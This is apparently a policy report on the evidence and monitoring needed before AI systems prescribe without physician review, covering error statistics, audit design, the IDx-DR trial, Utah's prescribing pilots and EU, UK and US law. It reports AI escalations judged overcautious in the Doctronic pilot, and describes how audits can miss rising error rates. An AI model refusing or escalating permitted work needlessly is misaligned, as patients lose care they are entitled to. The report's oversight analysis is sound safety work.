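(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% bound on the error rate at about 3/*n* when *n* cases contain no severe errors.

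| Cases with no severe error | Upper 95% bound | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A system that severely harms 1 patient in 1,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 300 cases without a severe error. Even if all 250 cases in Utah's first stage were free of severe errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. A single severe error would raise the number of cases needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700. Even that rate may be too high, since a service with 10,000 renewals a month would average ten severe errors in that time.

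A record with no reported errors is evidence of safety only if the checkers would have noticed errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the checkers notice only half of the severe errors, the upper bound on the severe error rate doubles to 6/*n*, and it takes 6,000 cases to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

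The upper bound can also be much higher for some patients than for the whole group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which deals with drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 clean cases were women who could be pregnant, the upper bound for them is 2%.

The checked cases must also resemble those the system will decide alone, so results from elsewhere may not apply. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined published studies of AI performance, measured on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of cancers from healthy scans. The average was about 0.89, but the expected range in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. The review concludes that nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to replace the radiologist with AI.

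### Why agreement with a reviewer proves little

If a physician approved 3,000 of the model's decisions, that doesn't mean 3,000 decisions were right. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which a clinician and a model judge each patient separately. Their percentages work out as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
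| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

Suppose the model and the clinician give the same wrong answer in the 15 cases where both fail. An organisation that treats the clinician as the standard would count 140 disagreements and estimate the model's error rate at 14%. The model's true error rate is 7.5%, and the clinician was wrong in 80 of the 140 disagreements. The organisation would also count the 15 shared errors as successes. If their errors were independent, the model and the clinician would both be wrong in only about 7 cases.

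Agreement is even less informative when the reviewer has seen the model's answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some of them saw labels suggested by a language model. Those workers adopted the suggestions so often that the model scored significantly better when judged against their labels. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster. Many of the quotes had several defensible labels, so a physician checking a dose might be harder to sway.

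The physician's answer can also influence the model's, as it did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. In an analysis of 58 cases from the trial, cited by Amoei and colleagues, the model gave all of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first. Agreement when the model answers second would be poor evidence that either was right.

Breast screening shows that when a reviewer and an AI disagree, the reviewer can be the one who is wrong. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used records from 50,000 women whose later health was known. Human readers settled the cases that needed a further opinion, and they overruled many of the AI's false alarms. But they also overruled its warnings about some women whose cancers were found later, between screenings or at the next round. An audit based on agreement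 with the human readers would have counted those correct warnings as the AI's mistakes.

### Better standards of correctness

When clinicians judge cases before seeing the model's answer, their judgements can also help test the model. Amoei and colleagues propose giving the same information to a fixed version of the model, then scoring both sets of judgements against a standard chosen in advance. This shows how much the clinicians' errors overlap with the model's.

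Measuring the overlap in errors precisely takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors could be shown to meet this limit in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few clinics could judge 20,000 cases this way, so the proposal is more practical for a large health system or a group of hospitals.

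A panel of experts who judge separately is a better standard than a single clinician, although it will still repeat any mistake that all its members share. Asking experts whether they like an answer doesn't work well. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) had five physicians rate answers to their own clinical questions, and the ratings did not track the accuracy or relevance of the literature cited.

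Matching guidelines isn't enough to justify removing the reviewer. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of cases contained a harmful recommendation.

Patient outcomes can show that both the experts and the model were wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. A study that took the first reader's opinion as the truth could not have found that the AI detected more cancers.

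Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, wants studies that follow patients forward in time and count prescribing errors, drug interactions and adverse events in different populations. He expects this to take years. Outcomes are also a noisy measure of decision quality, because many patients recover after a bad decision and some get worse after a good one. The practical answer is to use both outcomes and expert judgment. Blinded experts can judge whether each renewal was appropriate, while medical records show which patients were hospitalized or turned out to be pregnant.

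### What nobody sees once review stops

The errors that reviewers catch can show an organisation that something has changed. After full automation, a wrong renewal looks the same as a right one in the service's records unless the patient complains or someone investigates.

Changes are likely. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists new model versions from the provider, adjusted instructions and changes to the documents a system searches. The patients may also change, for instance if a service starts to advertise to older people. In the study of Google's mammography system, the data from a live test at 12 sites differed enough from the earlier data that the system needed a new threshold.

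Some monitoring needs no expert review. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends testing for changes in patients' characteristics as well as in performance. A service could compare patients' ages and kidney function each month with those in its original study. But this wouldn't detect a new guideline, which can change the correct decision even if the patients haven't changed.

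Monitoring only the cases that still go to people can miss failures in the automated ones. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) studies when a company can release software changes based on automated tests, without a live experiment. In a simulation, the tests stopped reflecting real results partway through. Monitoring the changes that still went through a live experiment detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs, while auditing a random 40% of the changes released on tests alone detected it in 96%. A renewal service would make a similar mistake if it judged its automated decisions by the ones it escalated to people.

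A random audit of automated cases avoids this problem but can be slow. Suppose a service handles 10,000 renewals a month and physicians check a random 5%, or 500. The service waits until the sample would contain 9 errors on average at the old error rate, and raises an alarm if it contains 15 or more. If nothing has changed, there is about a 4% chance of a false alarm. If the error rate has doubled, the average is 18 and the chance of an alarm is about 79%. The wait depends on how common the errors were:

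| Error rate before it doubled | Errors in the monthly sample, before and after | Time until the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 and 20 | About 4 weeks |
| 0.5% | 2.5 and 5 | About 4 months |
| 0.1% | 0.5 and 1 | 18 months |
| 0.01% | 0.05 and 0.1 | 15 years |

The audit detects a rise in common errors quite well but is poor at detecting a rise in rare ones. If severe errors went from 0.1% to 0.2%, the service would make about 360 of them in 18 months instead of 180. A service with 1,000 renewals a month would need 15 years for the same check. These times assume that the auditors recognise every error and that counting starts when the rate doubles.

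A more sensitive alarm would sound sooner but give more false alarms, a trade-off that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as central to monitoring. Checking more cases also speeds up detection, without adding false alarms. After a model update, a service could return to reviewing every case for a month, which would give it the same chance of detecting a doubling from 0.1% as 18 months of the 5% audit.

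An audit can also direct extra checks to the system's weak areas. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a language-model system that finds social information, such as housing problems, in clinical notes. The system's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The auditing software learned to sample the worst categories more often. A service should still check some cases at random, because a new fault may appear where nobody expects it.

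After a renewal, software can keep checking every patient's records, rather than a sample, for known dangers such as taking lisinopril during pregnancy, and alert a physician if it finds one. Amoei and colleagues also recommend naming the people who can pause the system.

### The diabetic retinopathy trial

The best-known precedent for removing the human reader is a 2017 trial of IDx-DR, which is not a language model but a system that checks photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 US primary care sites. The system had to decide whether each person had more than mild disease, and the researchers could fully analyse 819 results.

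| | System detected disease | System did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Disease absent | 65 | 556 | 621 |

After the planned statistical adjustments, the system detected 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). The FDA authorised it in 2018 to give results without a clinician interpreting the images.

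According to the trial's summary, the system exceeded a target of 85% sensitivity. The estimate was above 85%, but its confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The formal test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75%, which it clearly did. Specificity was comfortably above its target of 82.5%.

The trial had no group of patients examined by ordinary eye doctors. The case for automation rested partly on other studies. In those, ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by examining the eye directly, and fewer than half of people with diabetes had eye exams as often as recommended. If half of 1,000 people with the disease attend an exam and doctors detect 73% of those cases, they find 365. If primary care staff photographed all 1,000 and the system gave a result for 96%, it would find about 840. That figure is optimistic because a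 clinic won't photograph everyone and the patients still have to see a specialist. But it shows why an imperfect system could prevent more blindness than a better examination that many people never get.

Much of the trial's design would carry over to language models. The researchers set the goals in advance and tested the system where it would be used, with clinic staff who had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. The company that makes IDx-DR funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the company away from it until the data were final. Three expert readers, who didn't know the system's answers, judged more detailed photographs than the system received, and their majority judgment counted as the correct answer. Forty participants lacked a finished expert grading, so the researchers also calculated the result as if the system had been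 wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still above 75%.

An almost identical version of the system had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory study. The miss rate in real clinics was about four times higher, partly because of the harder reference standard. The drop in performance supports the argument in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) that a language model needs evidence of safe behaviour under realistic uncertainty, rather than good results on selected cases, before it triages patients alone.

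Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. IDx-DR answers one question from four photographs, and it first checks whether the photographs are good enough. A language model can give countless answers, and no comparable check can establish that a patient has mentioned everything important. A service could get closer to IDx-DR by restricting the model to a short list of drugs and two answers, "renew" or "escalate". It would also need to keep the same model version and instructions during and after the study, or repeat at least part of the study if either changes.

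*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that the system selects patients for referral and does not make a final diagnosis. A specialist therefore examines the people it flags before any treatment, and those it wrongly clears may be caught at their next annual screening. An automated prescription, by contrast, takes effect without a specialist's examination. Narrow automation can also miss what a person might notice in passing. In the trial, the system did not flag 13 of the 26 people with signs that can indicate another retinal disease, which it wasn't designed to find.

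Finally, 198 people with the disease were enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points, which is adequate when a system misses one case in eight. A trial of that size could show that a language model usually makes the right prescribing decision, but if severe errors must be rarer than 1 in 1,000, it would take thousands more cases to show that the model meets that limit.

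## The Utah prescription pilots

Utah has temporarily waived some of its rules so that AI systems can renew prescriptions and, since October 2026, start new ones for acne. Physicians were still approving every renewal by Doctronic's AI that month, so the results so far show how often physicians agree with the AI but don't show how patients fare without a physician. In about 6.5% of requests, the AI would have renewed a drug when the reviewing physician wanted more information first.

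### What the state waived

The pilots operate under regulatory mitigation agreements, which let a company use AI despite a state law or rule that might otherwise prevent it (Utah Code, 2024). According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, both the Office and the agency regulating the field must sign. For Doctronic, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The first term lasts up to 12 months, and the Office can end it at any time.

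Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is mostly a promise not to enforce certain rules. The Division will not act against the company for unlicensed practice if its AI renews prescriptions within the agreed terms. It relaxes some telehealth rules, so the AI does not have to keep medical records and make them available to patients. It also will not discipline clinicians just for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI decided. Patients keep their right to sue.

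### Doctronic's drug list and phases

The signed agreement lists 192 drugs for conditions such as asthma, high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctronic's AI can renew them but cannot start a drug or change a dose. The agreement excludes controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* that the pilot also excludes pain management drugs, but the agreement's list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers.

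The drugs on the list vary widely in risk. They include vitamin E and melatonin, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. A critic of the programme told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. The state has since removed two drugs, flecainide and butalbital. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones in some patients. Butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, can cause dependence, and it was on the list even though the programme excluded controlled substances.

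The AI must escalate a request if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, if the case is too complex, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can get only a limited number of refills per drug before they must see a clinician in person or by video.

Doctronic does not alert the doctor who first prescribed the drug when it renews a prescription, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), though it sends the data to Surescripts, where connected record systems can find it. In the lisinopril example, the doctor who knows about the pregnancy might therefore not learn of the renewal in time to stop it.

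The pilot has three successive phases: prior review, retrospective review, and a monthly sample audit. A second language model is also supposed to review every patient interaction throughout.

The signed agreement ended prior review after 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. The state later changed this so that each group of medications advances only after 250 prescriptions within that group and approval from the Office. If the groups are the nine drug classes on the agreement's list, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all nine groups advance.

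This is a real improvement. Only five drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients had requested all 192 drugs equally often, the original 250 cases would have included six or seven requests for those five. The new rule helps less within a large class. There are about 40 cardiovascular drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about six per drug, and very few would be for women who could be pregnant.

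### Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health

Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI cannot renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must stop and escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Doctronic's agreement describes its triggers for escalation more generally. Naming pregnancy is safer than relying on a general description, because the developer can build a fixed rule for it and the state can test whether the rule works.

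August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term medicines for stable adults. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the newer agreements, describes checks against Surescripts for drug interactions and gaps in treatment, and screening for suicidal thoughts. At first, prescribers review refills before they are issued, and the company needs the state's written approval to reduce that review.

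Nolla Health goes further because its app can start treatment. It scores a patient's acne from photos of the face taken from five angles, then chooses from eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot is limited to adults with mild or moderate acne and excludes oral drugs, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems. The company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

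Press accounts disagree about when Nolla can reduce review. HealthDay reports prior review for 100 patients, then retrospective review for 400, then monthly checks of at least 10%. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says the retrospective stage covers about 500 patients. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* says sampling begins once the pilot passes 500 prescriptions in total. The most likely explanation is that 500 is the total for both stages.

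Besides reaching those numbers, Nolla must match the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases, miss no "hard stops" and get the state's approval, according to Holland & Knight's summary. A hard stop is a case that the AI must pass to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug. Two physicians review each prescription in the first stage.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | August AI | Nolla Health |
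|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Renew long-term drugs for stable adults | Start and renew eight acne creams and gels |
| Prior review | 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | At first | 100 patients |
| Retrospective review | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | Later phases | 400 patients |
| Sample audit | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Not published in summaries | At least 10% a month |
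| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | Not published in summaries | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

In another pilot, which does not involve drugs, Expect Fitness uses AI to assign diagnoses and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Physical therapists review the plans at first.

### Doctronic's first results

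In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

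For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

The 65 cases in the top row matter most for safety. Under full automation, those patients would have received their drugs without the information the physician wanted. The AI was not necessarily wrong in all 65, since a laboratory result might have come back normal and the physician might then have approved the renewal. But the physicians judged each request from the information the AI had gathered, so some of the 655 agreed renewals may have been missing a fact that nobody asked for.

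The same data can produce quite different agreement rates, depending on what one counts:

| What counts as agreement | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewals that the physician also approved | 655 of 720 | 91% |
| All decisions that the physician endorsed | 848 of 1,000 | 85% |
| Requests where the AI did not recommend a renewal that the physician questioned | 935 of 1,000 | 93.5% |

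An AI that escalated every case would score 100% on the last measure but be useless. Comparing two pilots, or a company's claim with the state's figures, therefore requires checking which cases each denominator includes.

At the launch, a state spokesperson told Axios that the prescription recommendations from Doctronic's AI had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). That claim appears to come from the company's 99.2% figure for urgent-care visits, not prescription renewals. On renewals, physicians questioned about one in eleven recommendations. Nothing in the published results supports co-founder Adam Oskowitz's claim, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

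The state welcomes overcaution in a new system but would eventually like less of it. Escalating fewer cases would be hard to do safely unless the AI got better at telling which ones physicians would want to see. If it renewed a random half of its 280 escalated cases, it would send out 140 more renewals, and physicians would have wanted to see about 97 of them. The FAQ also says that agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but Doctronic's agreement lists the AI's approval rate among its benchmarks, which could create some pressure to escalate less.

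There is less information about harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. This is mildly reassuring, but a physician had approved every renewal, so the record can't show how patients would have fared if the AI had acted alone. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, so the state may not find out if a patient ends up in hospital and never tells the company.

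An outside team also tested whether people could deliberately make the system misbehave, a practice called red teaming. The Office says that the team reported potential vulnerabilities, but that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and prevent the AI from supplying controlled substances. These safeguards are a reasonable defence against people seeking opioids, but they are less helpful when a patient hides a side effect to keep taking her tablets, probably without seeing this as an attack on the system.

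The benefits are also mostly unmeasured, because the state scheduled those measurements for later phases. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem the company wants to solve (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). His figure includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a faster renewal does little for them.

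### What the thresholds can detect

Legion's agreement rate must be above 98% in the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. In the next 1,000 requests, it can have at most nine.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about the true rate. Four disagreements in 250 are compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 4%. Nine in 1,000 are compatible with about 0.4% to 1.7%. Here are the chances of passing each stage for different true rates:

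| True disagreement rate | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Under 0.01% |

The two stages together are quite a good filter. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% has about a 13% chance of passing the first stage but almost no chance of passing the second. However, the second stage uses retrospective review, so by the time the system failed, physicians would have disagreed with about 30 decisions that had already taken effect.

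Doctronic's early results would have fallen far short of Legion's standard. If physicians questioned 9% of Legion's decisions, it would have about a one in a million chance of getting through its first 250 requests. The comparison is a little unfair to Doctronic, which has a much broader drug list, and the state may count disagreements differently in the two pilots. Still, the pilots' standards are very different, since Nolla could advance with a disagreement rate that would stop Legion.

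A 99% threshold may also be too strict for a good system. Suppose two careful physicians would disagree about 2% of renewals because one of them prefers more recent laboratory tests. An AI as good as either physician would then have only about a 0.5% chance of passing Legion's second stage. The easiest way for the company to pass would be to use more lenient reviewers.

Careless reviewers would also make a system more likely to pass. If physicians noticed only half of the decisions they would normally object to, a system with a true rate of 3% would appear to have a rate of 1.5%, and its chance of passing the first stage would rise from 13% to about 68%. The thresholds therefore depend on reviewers staying alert, which the state could check by planting errors.

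These thresholds also give every disagreement the same weight. Legion could pass its first stage with four disagreements, whether they were trivial or dangerous. Even if none of the 1,250 reviewed requests contained a severe error, the true rate of severe errors could still be up to about 0.24%, or one in 400, by the rule of three.

Nolla's separate rule about hard stops is better in this respect, because one missed exclusion blocks the company however well it does otherwise. But the rule tests the system only on patients who should trigger a hard stop. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the AI escalates all ten, it could still be missing up to about 26% of such cases. The state could get much stronger evidence by testing the app on several hundred invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop.

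The 95% requirement is fairly lenient with so few patients. An app that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time has about an 18% chance of passing on 100 cases. Nolla says its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, NDTV Profit reports. An app with a true agreement rate of 96% would have about a 79% chance of passing. These standards are easier to defend for acne creams, which usually cause only redness and peeling as side effects, than they would be for blood thinners.

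### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The Board said it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It also warned that patients who repeatedly renew prescriptions without a fresh assessment may stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. The department also complained that 11 of the Board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

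The reply addresses the danger to patients in April 2026, but not the Board's main worry. If the pilot is safe because of prior review, its safety is not a reason to think that the later phases will be safe without that review. Officials said the AI must show consistent safety before each new phase, but they have published no numerical limit on disagreement for Doctronic.

The Board's case also has a weakness, because it compares the AI with a physician who reassesses the patient at every refill. The state argues in its own memorandum that many ordinary refills involve no such reassessment. If so, the AI's questions about side effects and new medicines might be more thorough than the review many patients get now. Nobody has compared the two directly. A useful trial would send some requests through the AI and others through ordinary clinics, then have experts judge the decisions without knowing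 which were which.

The American Medical Association sides with the Board and warns that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", as The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, said at the launch that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. The warning is fair, but it includes no estimate of how large the risks are or how they compare with the risk of running out of medication.

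The health policy scholar Michelle Mello warned of "scope creep" in *JAMA Health Forum*, according to TechTarget. By this she meant that a company could make large changes to a tool after the state has accepted it and face less scrutiny than it did the first time. Doctronic's agreement allows amendments to the company's proposal with written approval from the Office's director. So far, the published changes have made the pilot stricter. But KSL reports that Nolla is exploring birth control and hopes to treat patients from the age of 13. Evidence about acne creams for adults would not justify either expansion.

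The dispute seems to have improved the process. The Board now has a working group that discusses proposed pilots with the Office. HealthDay reports that Nolla met with the Board before receiving approval, and that a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

### The FDA's position

Utah can waive only its own rules, such as those governing the practice of medicine. The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software that diagnoses or treats disease. A legal commentary in Mondaq points out that Utah's permission therefore leaves open whether Doctronic needs federal clearance.

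The FDA has not intervened in the pilots so far. In January 2026 it took no position on Doctronic's programme and said the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that by July the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, thought it might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or later decide that the technology needs authorisation.

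The FDA reviewed UpDoc's insulin app, which stays within a clinician's limits, but it has not reviewed Doctronic's system, which may eventually renew a blood thinner without any clinician seeing the request. There may be a legal reason to treat them differently, but the difference does not match the risk to patients. Utah therefore relies on its own thresholds and reviewers for checks that a federal review might otherwise provide. Other states may soon face the same problem, since Doctronic's founders were talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri in January.

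### How far the pilots have advanced

Early coverage often overstated the pilots' autonomy. Straight Arrow News, for example, described Utah as letting AI renew prescriptions without human oversight, when physicians were approving each one. Physicians were still doing so in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

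Doctronic's first 12-month term ended that month. The agreement does not renew automatically, and it is unclear whether the state had formally extended it by December. Nolla began on 5 October with prior review of its first 100 patients. August AI's and Legion's agreements also start with prior review. There is no public confirmation that any of the four had moved beyond prior review by December 2026.

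## What the law requires and who answers for errors

Most laws on automated decisions require that a person be able to step in, but only a few require someone to review each case before the decision takes effect. EU law restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. California and Arizona go further by requiring a clinician to decide before a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a reviewer who catches very few may still comply, and she may also take the blame for the ones she misses.

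### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The law allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

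Decisions based on health data face a stricter test, which requires suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 would therefore allow a European service to renew lisinopril automatically if the patient explicitly agreed and could ask for human review afterwards, though national prescribing rules might still forbid it.

Much depends on how courts interpret the word "solely". The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked but kept the weight of each factor secret. It maintained that only its clients made the decisions.

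The judges disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If the judges had ruled otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the bank generally couldn't have given her one because it wouldn't have known how the score worked. The judges also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so the article protects people even if they don't object. The judgment did not ban credit scoring, and it left the German court to check whether national law authorised it.

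The same reasoning could apply to a physician who approves a model's decisions, although the case concerned a score that one company passed to another. A high approval rate wouldn't prove that she relies on the model too much, so a court would learn more from how she handled planted errors. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a system is automated whenever its operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

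Article 22 could still change. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) warned that a European Commission proposal would move it away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appears to have dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

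The EU AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Article 14 requires providers to design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises the article as requiring that those people be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

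Article 14 does not generally require a person to review a system's output before it is acted on. A hospital might comply by having staff watch an automated system and intervene when something looks wrong. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would probably include a prescribing system, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Language-model services change often,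 so providers and regulators may well disagree about which updates count as significant.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, a provider can't make a high-risk system low-risk simply by requiring a person to be involved. For example, software that listens to queued emergency calls and alerts a call-taker to life-threatening ones is high-risk even though the call-taker decides whom to help first.

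Some systems with minor tasks are exempt, such as one that sorts documents into folders or finds the relevant legal provisions. But in its draft, the European Commission considers a system's role decisive once it recommends an outcome in a specific case. Even a reviewer with full power to overturn the recommendation would not make the system exempt. This makes the draft stricter than Bauer's description of it, in which the test is whether the person can in fact overturn the output.

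The draft also describes what a proper review involves when software compares officials' finished decisions with earlier ones and flags one as unusual. The reviewer has to consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the flag. This is a sensible standard for other reviews too. However, the guidance is not binding, and the Commission has yet to publish separate guidance on how to comply with the duties.

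A system that sets the price of someone's health insurance is high-risk, but the draft does not count a system that decides whether to pay their claim as high-risk. This gap is surprising because a refused claim can do far more harm than a higher premium. Article 22 of the GDPR may still protect the claimant if the insurer refuses the claim automatically.

Regulators will also struggle to tell whether oversight works. As Bauer points out, they can see that an organisation appointed and trained a reviewer, but they can't see from the output how well the reviewer catches errors. A hospital with perfect training records could have reviewers who catch only 10% of errors.

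### The UK's change of approach

The UK loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* explains that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in UK law, while the EU version remains in force. UK organisations can now automate most significant decisions without fitting one of the three exceptions, provided they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

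The stricter rules still apply to sensitive information, including health data. They would therefore cover an automated prescription renewal, while an automated refusal of a car loan would usually come under the looser rules.

The UK law also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations have to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. This definition is better than "solely" alone, because clicking "approve" without reading is clearly not meaningful involvement. It remains unclear whether the involvement of a reviewer who reads every case but misses most of the errors counts as meaningful.

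### Insurance denials in California and Arizona

US health insurers often refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes how Cigna handled some of these refusals. Software checked whether each test or procedure was on the list Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

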